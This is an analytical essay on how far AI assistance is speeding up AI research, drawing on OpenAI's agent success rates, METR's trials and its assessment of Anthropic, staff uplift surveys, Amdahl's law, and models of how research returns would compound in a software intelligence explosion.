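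Results vary a lot with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs finished models for users). They may have struggled with serving code, even though coding is supposed to be what models do best, because it has to be fast, correct and compatible with a large existing system, and much of what an engineer knows about that system may not be written down. In Anthropic's speed-up exercise, by contrast, the model gets everything it needs at the start.

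Some of the more convincing evidence is that researchers at OpenAI now ask colleagues for help less often. Posts to one of the company's main internal help channels have declined, and as far as the company knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel with human helpers. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. People wouldn't ask colleagues less often unless the agents' answers were usually good enough. Researchers also ran more experiments each in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company had far more computing power by then, which would have raised the number anyway.

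OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work it measured, so the two figures aren't comparable. Common definitions would make such comparisons easier. In November OpenAI renewed its proposal that AI companies publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, but it gave no date for its own next update.

### Why real work looks harder than the benchmarks

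Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates, with three and six hours as the middle of the two bands, allows a rough comparison with METR's results. The fit gives a 50% horizon of about 0.9 hours in March and 2.4 hours in October. The October figure is about a seventeenth of a 40-hour week. The increase implies a doubling about every five months, slightly slower than METR's 3.6 months. Four data points and a changing mix of tasks make these estimates imprecise, but the difference in horizon length is too big to be an accident of the fit.

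*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, finds an even larger gap at 80% reliability. Naam used general benchmark scores to estimate METR-style horizons for the models in use, and his estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He argues that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on the wrong charts, and that the gap is growing.

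I think Naam is right about the level, and that the charts are a poor guide to how much real work a company can hand over to models.

But part of the gap arises because the two measures count different things. In METR's original study, the people who set the times were usually new to the code. A job that takes a newcomer a week might take a member of the team a day or two, so an hour on METR's scale is probably less work than an hour at OpenAI. OpenAI's measure also counts any human intervention as a failure to work unaided, even if the agent would eventually have succeeded and the researcher only wanted to save time.

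Those differences probably don't explain all of it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index of general capabilities. A pass mark doesn't show how close the models came, and Epoch AI mostly researches and writes about AI rather than building it. But nobody can write an automatic test for good results in this work, and the same is true of much AI research.

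### What people still do

OpenAI maintains that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). According to its September report, people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

High-level planning makes up only a tiny fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, but this can understate their role in planning, because a decision can take one sentence and the code to carry it out thousands of lines. OpenAI's interviews with its researchers are more informative. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers criticised the agents' research judgment, complained of "AI slop", and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate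 key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

Anthropic estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work of research, and argues that even if Claude never develops good research taste, people who spend most of their time setting direction can steer far more research than before. This seems right as long as the rest of the work gets done without them, but at OpenAI's current success rates, researchers still have to fix or redo a good deal of it.

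Judging results has become a larger part of researchers' work. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck, even though an automated reviewer reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's public website. OpenAI also had trouble checking results. A day after releasing a set of mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can find a sign error by reading the proof, but a researcher who doubts the result of a training experiment may have to pay to run it again.

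People also decide who gets the computing power. AI agents have made this choice harder, because staff at Anthropic now have far more ideas, projects and tools than the company can pursue. There is little evidence on how well a model would allocate computing power. Anthropic's next-step test covers only single steps within one investigation, where a bad choice wastes an afternoon. Giving thousands of chips to one team instead of another can commit a company for months, and the company may never learn what the other team would have achieved.

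## How much faster is AI progress because of AI assistance?

The best available estimate, from METR, is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did until late 2025, and that AI assistance accounts for most of the speedup. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Even a threefold speedup would be smaller than the increase Anthropic's researchers report in their own output, but there are good reasons to expect such a gap.

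### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that can use them. The same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, applies to research. If a share p of a project becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes 40% of the time on a project and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, and coding now takes 4% of the original project time. The whole project goes 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56, times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.67.

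Here p is the share of time that coding took before AI arrived. With AI, coding takes only about 6% of the project's time (0.04 out of 0.64), so a manager who looked at current timesheets might conclude that coding never took much time. The engineers would correctly report that they code ten times faster.

The law's main weakness as a forecast is that it assumes the project stays the same. When AI makes code quick to write, a team can run a short simulation instead of a long training run, which shrinks some of the other 60% too. But the arithmetic is still a problem for anyone who expects very large speed-ups, because AI has to speed up more than 90% of a project to make it go ten times faster. The title of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay about a well-known scenario of rapid automation, suggests the same problem.

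### METR's developer trials

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks on software they mostly knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut the time by 20%, so their estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5.

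One participant described some causes of the slowdown in a LessWrong discussion of *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. This developer had lost time repeatedly cleaning up the same small breaches of a project's coding conventions, and had only just found a setting that rings a bell when the AI finishes. Both problems are easy to fix, so some of the slowdown probably came from inexperience with the tools. The developers also knew their code unusually well, so the AI had less to add.

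METR began a second trial in late 2025, but by then many developers found AI too useful to give up. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The raw results were an 18% speed-up for developers returning from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, and both margins of error included no effect. The bigger problem was that developers chose which tasks to submit. One told METR (2026) about holding back tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, because they might be randomly assigned to be done without AI.

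A trial can miss a large speed-up if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, and four tasks that take 5 hours each either way. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the remaining tasks take 20 hours with or without AI, so the trial shows no speed-up.

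METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. METR then began changing the experiment.

In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the gain in speed to exceed the gain in value, since people often spend the time they save on less important work. On one question about value, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. However, METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that AI slowed participants down.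 The trial and the survey involved different people, but the trial's result is still a reason to suspect that the survey figures are too high.

### What would a fourfold uplift mean?

Anthropic's staff report larger gains. According to a LessWrong post by wunan, the company's heaviest users of Claude put their uplift in late 2025 at a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x, so a few must have given very high figures. In the March 2026 poll of 130 staff, the median was about 4x. Anthropic said it took the figure seriously and found it "consistent with our own internal experience of the model".

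METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, about Claude Opus 4.6, for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The March poll had a large enough sample but did not address calibration, which METR also raised. If Anthropic's staff misjudged their speed by the same factor as the developers in the 2025 trial, a reported 4x speedup would be about 2.7x. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to different people using much better tools.

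Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked what the 4x meant. On one reading, Anthropic's AI is worth as much to it as having no AI but employees who get four hours of work done every hour without tiring. Greenblatt calls this a fourfold serial labour acceleration. A fourfold parallel labour acceleration is like having four times as many employees, each working at normal speed.

Making researchers four times faster speeds up research more than hiring four times as many. A researcher who thinks four times faster can finish ten dependent steps in a quarter of the time, but four researchers can't start step seven until someone has finished step six. They also duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Economic models often treat N times as many people as equivalent to N^λ times the speed, with λ below 1. If λ were 0.5, four times the staff would only double the speed, and a company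 would need sixteen times the staff to match the effect of making its researchers four times faster.

An engineer who runs four agents at once and reports four times the output may be describing something closer to a parallel speedup. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic was getting a 4x serial speedup. The poll was about output, so its result and Greenblatt's doubts could both be right.

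Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started instead from the eightfold rise in code merged per Anthropic engineer. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this rise implies that researchers became more than twice as productive. One of the models gives 2.83x, the square root of eight, by assuming that coding and all other work matter equally and that only coding has increased. But the argument also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain, so Kwa's result is probably too high, and others at METR disagree with it.

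### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR needed evidence from inside a company to find out whether models were improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic gave a METR team access between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and the team's combined effort was equivalent to roughly two and a half people working full-time. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw Anthropic's analyses of its own speed-up and its forecasts for a future model.

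The benchmark scores covered models that Anthropic hadn't released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the records included the day each model became available to most employees. These dates put internal and public models on one timeline, which matters because a model can help with research long before customers can use it. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to.

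*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion about it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

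### How the capabilities index works

METR's main measurement uses an index because no single benchmark lasts long enough. Models score near zero on a hard test for a while, improve quickly, and then get almost everything right, after which the test can't tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests into one scale. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), treats a model's score on a benchmark as

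score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose α is 1, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 4. A model with a capability of 2 scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 4 scores 98% and 50%. The hard benchmark separates the two models by 38 percentage points, compared with only 10 on the easy one. As long as some models have been tested on both benchmarks, the method can also compare a model tested only on the easy one with a model tested only on the hard one.

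Epoch AI rescales the results to make them easier to read. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any acceleration in the scores isn't built into the method. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which METR used to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Current pace, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
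| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x |

At 1.9x, Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. METR gives two possible explanations for why the result is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, or its earlier figures may have been too low. In the second case, part of the doubling is an artefact.

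METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff already had some help from chatbots and early agents during the period used for comparison, so the multiplier compared with no AI at all would be slightly higher.

This help still comes through people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". (In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.)

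### The evidence that readers can't see

The 80% figure is the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Anthropic was entitled to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

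Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, since METR presumably wouldn't have arrived at 80% from the index alone. But METR also found much of the non-public evidence ambiguous, so seeing it may not settle the matter.

Anthropic's earlier statements partly support the doubling, but not the 80%. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. This is close to the later 1.9x, but both figures rest on Anthropic's data, so they aren't independent.

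The index also covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that reinforcement learning improves most. If a company got better at such training, its index would rise faster than its models' general usefulness. METR therefore limits its claim to well-specified tasks and calls the link to broader ability uncertain. It also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On a nearly saturated test, a few flawed questions can hide a real improvement, which makes recent scores less reliable.

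### A faster trend or a single jump?

Any estimate of acceleration depends on where the analyst puts the break in the trend. Estimates of an earlier speed-up, around the arrival of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before they answer), range from 1.4x to 2.3x. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI split the models by type and found a rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024, against 6 for other models, a ratio of 2.3. METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

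To guard against choosing a convenient break, researchers can fit several curves to older data and see which best predicts newer data. When Epoch AI did this, three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. METR instead repeated its analysis with other choices, which produced a range from 1.1x to 2.9x. All of these results are above 1, but 1.1x would be a very small acceleration.

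Several critics think that Anthropic's models made a single jump, and that METR may have mistaken part of it for a faster trend. For example, suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and one unusually good model adds an extra 8 points halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would rise 27 points a year, 1.8 times the normal pace, even though the pace was the same before and after the jump.

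Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, is the obvious candidate for a model whose development was sped up by AI assistance. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether the model did better just because it was about five times larger, and doubted that a feedback loop had begun. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic said at the time that the gains it could identify came from human research done without significant help from AI, though it declined to share the details.

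The scores of later internal models are METR's best reply to the view that progress jumped once, at Mythos, without speeding up. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone would fit that view, but that the unreleased ones rule it out because progress did not return to its old rate after Mythos.

But a jump and a faster pace can both be real. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. dprkay also notes that two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and suspects that they are different versions of the same pretrained models. If so, the graph contains fewer independent data points than it seems. A pace of 1.63x is still a large acceleration, and given how few models there are, it may be as good an estimate as 1.9x.

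The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024) that Anthropic's speedup may instead come from large-scale reasoning training. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, as the ordinary Epoch index shows, which may be the same effect a year later.

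This explanation is attractive partly because it accounts for the timing, since METR itself thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It is also a reason not to read too much into industry-wide trends. Todd gives a similar example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total grows, even if neither company's own growth rate increases.

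In METR's account, other factors sped up progress in late 2025, and AI is now the main reason it remains fast. That could well be true, since the gains from a larger model or a new training method eventually run out, and agents were quickly becoming more useful in the same months. But for the pace to have stayed roughly the same, the effect of the other factors must have faded about as fast as the effect of AI grew. The interviews and redacted data may show this, but from the public data it is hard to distinguish METR's account from nostalgebraist's.

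### Did computing power or hiring cause it?

Anthropic has far more chips and staff than it had in 2024, but that growth can explain an acceleration only if the growth itself sped up. If computing power had tripled every year, for example, the earlier trend would already include its effect.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Lorica (2026) also reports this in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Compute is probably the most important alternative cause to rule out, and METR saw the figures for each kind of training. METR's conclusion is also some evidence against nostalgebraist's view, because a big expansion of reasoning training would normally use much more compute. It doesn't rule out a better method that used the same amount.

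METR also considered headcount. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, assumes that Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate. If quadrupling the staff only doubles research speed, no plausible amount of hiring could have doubled the company's overall progress within a year anyway. A few exceptional recruits or one very good human idea could matter more than headcount, and METR lists such non-AI factors among the reasons its estimate of AI's contribution could be too high. It also thinks progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look more impressive than it is.

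### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to increase research labour to double the speed of AI progress. If computing power grows as before, software progress has to provide all the extra speed. If the two had been contributing equally, software progress would have to go three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the speed of software progress with the same chips takes nine times as much labour, because 9^0.5 = 3.

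With L for the labour uplift, overall progress is (√L + 1)/2 times as fast as before:

| Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2x | 1.5x |
| 9x | 3x | 2x |
| 16x | 4x | 2.5x |

Cotra thinks that software progress would have to be two to three times as fast, given the uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. Squaring this range gives a required uplift of 4x to 9x. Cotra then raises the figure to perhaps 10x because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. This uplift is serial, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring more people, however many.

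The table also helps compare the other estimates. The 4x from Anthropic's March poll, taken at face value as serial uplift, would make progress about 1.5 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. That would require an uplift of about 1.7x to 2.6x. So METR's estimate requires either that researchers' uplift grew a great deal between March and October, or that something other than AI contributed more than METR thinks.

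Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now informally report an uplift of about 12x, close to the required 10x. This agreement is encouraging but weak, because self-reports have been too high before and the 10x figure depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour mattered somewhat more, a smaller uplift would be enough.

### What OpenAI's figures add

OpenAI published figures on its agents' use and success rates in September and updated them in November. These figures are better evidence about researchers' productivity than about how fast OpenAI's models improve. According to the November update, agents working unaided in October succeeded at between a third and a half of tasks that take a researcher two to eight hours. If agents completed 40% of all research work without taking any human time, and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that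 research would go about 1.67 times as fast (1/0.6). Partial help with the other tasks would raise this, perhaps a lot, while the time people spend briefing agents and checking their work would lower it. A tenfold speedup would require very effective help with nearly all the remaining work.

OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. If AI assistance is the main reason for Anthropic's doubling, OpenAI's progress should therefore have sped up again by now, even if Anthropic has better internal models or uses them better. On the public Epoch index, nostalgebraist finds only one break in OpenAI's trend, in 2024, and roughly steady progress since. This is some evidence against METR's explanation, but the public index leaves out unreleased models, and the case for a lasting acceleration at Anthropic depended on them.

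## Would each round of improvement make the next one faster?

AI assistance could double the speed of research without causing any further acceleration. For progress to keep accelerating, the models produced by faster research must speed up research again, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If software improvements alone could sustain this, with no new chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Published estimates put AI research close to the threshold between speeding up and slowing down, with error margins that extend well to either side.

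### Ideas get harder to find

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is the standard source for the pessimistic side. They compared research effort with results in fields such as farming, drug development and computer hardware, and found that steady progress took more and more researchers. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues cite the best-known example in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers on how AI might develop after it reaches human level. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power per chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

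AI research has already used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. A company can make each of these discoveries only once. AI companies have kept up the pace of progress partly by hiring, and their staff has more than doubled each year since late 2022.

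Adding AI researchers would be much easier than adding human ones. As Genewein and colleagues point out, a company could run 18 times as many of them within hours by taking chips away from other work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, because it can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher one workday. The true number could be ten times lower or higher, and the estimate assumes that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than today's models do.

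Such a jump in the workforce would happen once. For progress to compound, the company also needs to keep expanding its workforce on the same chips, with each improvement letting it run more or better AI researchers.

### A model with one crucial number

A simple model shows what compounding requires. Let S be software efficiency, and let I be all the research effort to date. Suppose that

S = I^r

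The exponent r is the returns to software research: the number of times S doubles when total effort doubles once. Suppose also that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort per month is proportional to S:

dI/dt = kS

To double S, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before it. But the company now supplies effort twice as fast, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

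2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work and the company has twice as many researchers to do it, so the time stays the same. Above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and below 1, each is slower. If the first doubling takes three months, the model gives these results:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
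| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 14 months | 74 months |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 1 month | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 4 days | 10 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With full automation, a company would achieve this in about six years even at r = 0.8, where progress keeps slowing down. With a workforce of constant size, it would take about 256 years at r = 1, because each doubling would take twice as long as the last. So full automation could be transformative even if r is too low for an explosion.

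The time for the first doubling matters as much as r. If it took one month instead of three, all the times in the table would be a third as long, and ten doublings at r = 0.8 would take about 25 months. The first doubling depends mostly on how much automation increases research effort at the start, which is a separate question from whether progress then compounds.

### Why nobody expects infinite progress

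At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 27.5 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Researchers who use such models generally expect them to stop matching reality before that point. A formula for accelerating AI progress could still be useful for a while, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish well until they run short of food.

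The formula also treats improvement as continuous. In practice, a company has to find a change, build it in and start using the new version. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time never falls below one day, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, so progress by that date is finite, however much each generation adds.

Improvement could reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times shrank fast enough for their sum to be finite. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers ran on the computers they were improving, each doubling of computer speed would halve the time to the next doubling. If the doublings took two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years, but real chip factories couldn't keep to that schedule.

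Growth can still be extremely fast without becoming infinite. If a system improved by 10% in its first month, 20% in its second, 30% in its third and so on, it would be about 310 times as good after a year. Ord thinks the growth rate could plausibly climb from its human pace to a much faster machine pace, stay there for a while, and then fall as the system approaches some ceiling.

Some measures could also reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model correctly completed every task of the kind METR tests, but that model might still be worse than people at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas.

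### How large is r?

To estimate r, researchers usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over a period of steady progress. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.51-fold a year and research staff about 2.36-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these figures gives an r of 1.07, so each doubling of effort slightly more than doubles efficiency.

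Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reviewed several ways to measure such returns. Their best data, from the chess program Stockfish, gave an r of about 0.83. They also found that simply dividing growth rates overestimates the returns for computer chess, probably by a lot. This is a serious concern because several of the other estimates use that method.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published two of the most influential analyses. Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. They calculated ratios of growth rates in several software fields and got values from 1 to 4.

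In "How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden combined a central r of 1.2 with estimates of the initial speed-up from full automation and of how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. These are years of progress at the recent pace, which is partly due to additional chips. The percentages depend heavily on judgement, since nobody has good data on the limits of software.

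In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) got the highest central estimate in the table below, 1.89 for language models, but warned that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

| Source | Data | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several software fields | None given | 1–4 |
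| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges come from different methods and confidence levels, so their widths aren't strictly comparable. Erdil and colleagues also studied software outside AI. For SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, their 90% interval was 1.28 to 6.90, entirely above 1. For linear programming, a common method for finding the best plan under constraints, it was 0.25 to 3.10. Returns may really differ between fields, so it is risky to infer the value for frontier models from chess or vision.

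Chan and colleagues list reasons why the estimates could be too high or too low. One is that the companies' computing power grew rapidly during the years in the data. Some discoveries, including the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), help much more at large scale, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips might have gained less from them. The historical r would then overestimate r during a software intelligence explosion.

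Most estimates leave out improvements to post-training and scaffolds, which would make the estimates too low. Counting researchers is also difficult. Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published papers in a field, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped.

The basic measurements are uncertain too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast algorithms improve, from 1.5-fold a year in small models to tenfold a year for all the methods behind a finished model. If research effort triples every year, 1.5-fold progress gives an r of 0.37, threefold gives 1, and tenfold gives 2.1. Because estimates of algorithmic progress vary this much, the central estimates of r just above 1 are only weak evidence that r exceeds 1.

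### When people still do part of the work

The simple model starts from the point when AI can do all the research. In it, researchers also matter only for their total output, so enough poor researchers can replace any good one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the usual assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he would.

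Tadepalli distinguishes AI's efficiency (how much research it does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do) from its capability (the share of research tasks it can do). Sustained acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually slow the rest of the research, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks.

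However efficient AI becomes, the tasks left to people limit total research output to

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the output of the human staff alone, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more work on some tasks can make up for less on others. If people must do 10% of the tasks and σ is 0, so no task can replace another, research can be at most ten times as fast, as Amdahl's law implies. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 370 times.

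The limit rises as people's share shrinks. To estimate how quickly the share shrinks, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. By this calculation, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. For example, one doubling would cut people's share from 10% to 4% and raise the limit at σ = 0 from 10 times to 25 times.

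Each kind of improvement has its own r, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and both values exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Efficiency had the lower value in 80% of the simulations. The 49% figure depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so Tadepalli emphasises that it isn't the probability of an explosion.

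The capability estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, so a model with a long enough time horizon could do any kind of work. But models can fail at short tasks that require judgement, as METR found when it asked them to design new evaluations. If research contains many such tasks, people's share of the work could shrink quickly at first and then hardly at all.

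Cunningham and colleagues ask the more immediate question of whether each gain in capability already raises research productivity enough to sustain acceleration. By their rough calculation, one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise productivity by 15%. To estimate the actual effect, they assume that AI gave Anthropic's staff no uplift in February 2025 and a fourfold uplift 16 points later. That works out at about 9% a point, and they think even this is probably too high.

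So acceleration was probably not self-sustaining over that period, but the average could hide a rising trend. Anthropic's staff now informally report an uplift of 12x. If that is accurate, the increase would meet the 15% threshold as long as the models had gained no more than about eight points in the meantime. But the 12x figure is self-reported, and multiplying researchers' output raises total research productivity by a smaller factor.

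Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. By Amdahl's law, an AI that can improve only one of two training stages that use equal resources can never save more than half the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where AI can test its work with few resources.

### Duplicated effort and falling returns

A million AI researchers working in parallel would often try the same ideas. The estimates of r already include this effect to some extent, but duplication also changes how quickly progress accelerates at a given r. If N times as many researchers work N^λ times as fast, the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

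2^(λ(1/r − 1))

The simple model assumes no duplication of research effort (λ = 1). With λ = 0.5 and a first doubling of three months, ten doublings take 23 months at r = 1.2, compared with 19 in the simple model. At r = 0.8, they take 46 months, compared with 74. Duplication weakens both the acceleration and the slowdown because, for the same r, it implies that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more gradually.

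Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, calculate that fully automated research could reach ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years if r stayed at recent estimates and nothing else slowed progress. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months and average results from three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and r of about 1.39.

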